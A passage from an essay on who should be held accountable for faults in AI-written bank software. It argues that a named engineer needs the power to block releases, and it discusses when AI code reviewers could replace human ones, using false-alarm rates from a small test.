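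Charpentier applies the idea to AI-written code. A company can blame the engineer who clicked "accept", even if that engineer had to approve too many changes to understand them. Charpentier's test is whether the reviewer had the time, competence, authority and tools to challenge the code. The subcontractor's reviewer had never seen the bank's rule, so blaming that person would be unfair and wouldn't prevent the next omission.

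The senior bank managers whom British regulators hold responsible have power over staff and budgets, but a junior engineer at a subcontractor usually does not. The accountable person must therefore be able to block a release, demand the specification and ask for more time, and any refusal must be recorded. If a manager overrules the engineer, the manager becomes the accountable person. The engineer's employer, not the engineer, pays for any loss.

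Even under these rules, a vendor that wants somebody to blame can dismiss the engineer, and the bank may never hear about it. But if nobody is named, TSB-style assurances can pass through several companies without anyone having to ask what they mean.

### What if AI reviewers outperform people?

AI reviewers already find many bugs that people have missed, and they cost very little. If they become better than people at finding a particular kind of fault, a rule requiring human review could waste money and make the code less safe. The proposal should let the companies replace a human reviewer with an AI one when tests on their own code justify it.

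They could plant known faults in copies of the payments module and give the same copies to people and to AI reviewers. The test should count false alarms as well as missed faults. *An AI Model Caught 9 Of 10 Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) describes a small test by the security company Escape, in which a cheap model examined 20 pieces of code. It flagged nine of the ten flawed pieces but also five of the ten safe ones. If it had the same error rates on 1,000 functions, ten of them flawed, it would flag nine flawed functions and 495 safe ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right. Twenty samples are far too few to predict how the model would perform on a bank's code, and Escape sells a competing way to find security flaws. But the calculation shows why a high detection rate isn't enough when most code is safe.

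An AI reviewer could do much of the checking, but the vendor would remain accountable. The reviewer has no money to compensate the bank, and its provider's standard terms don't guarantee that its reviews will be correct. The vendor would still decide whether to rely on the reviewer and would be liable to the bank if that decision turned out to be wrong. The accountable engineer would determine which faults the reviewer had been shown to find and arrange other checks for the rest.
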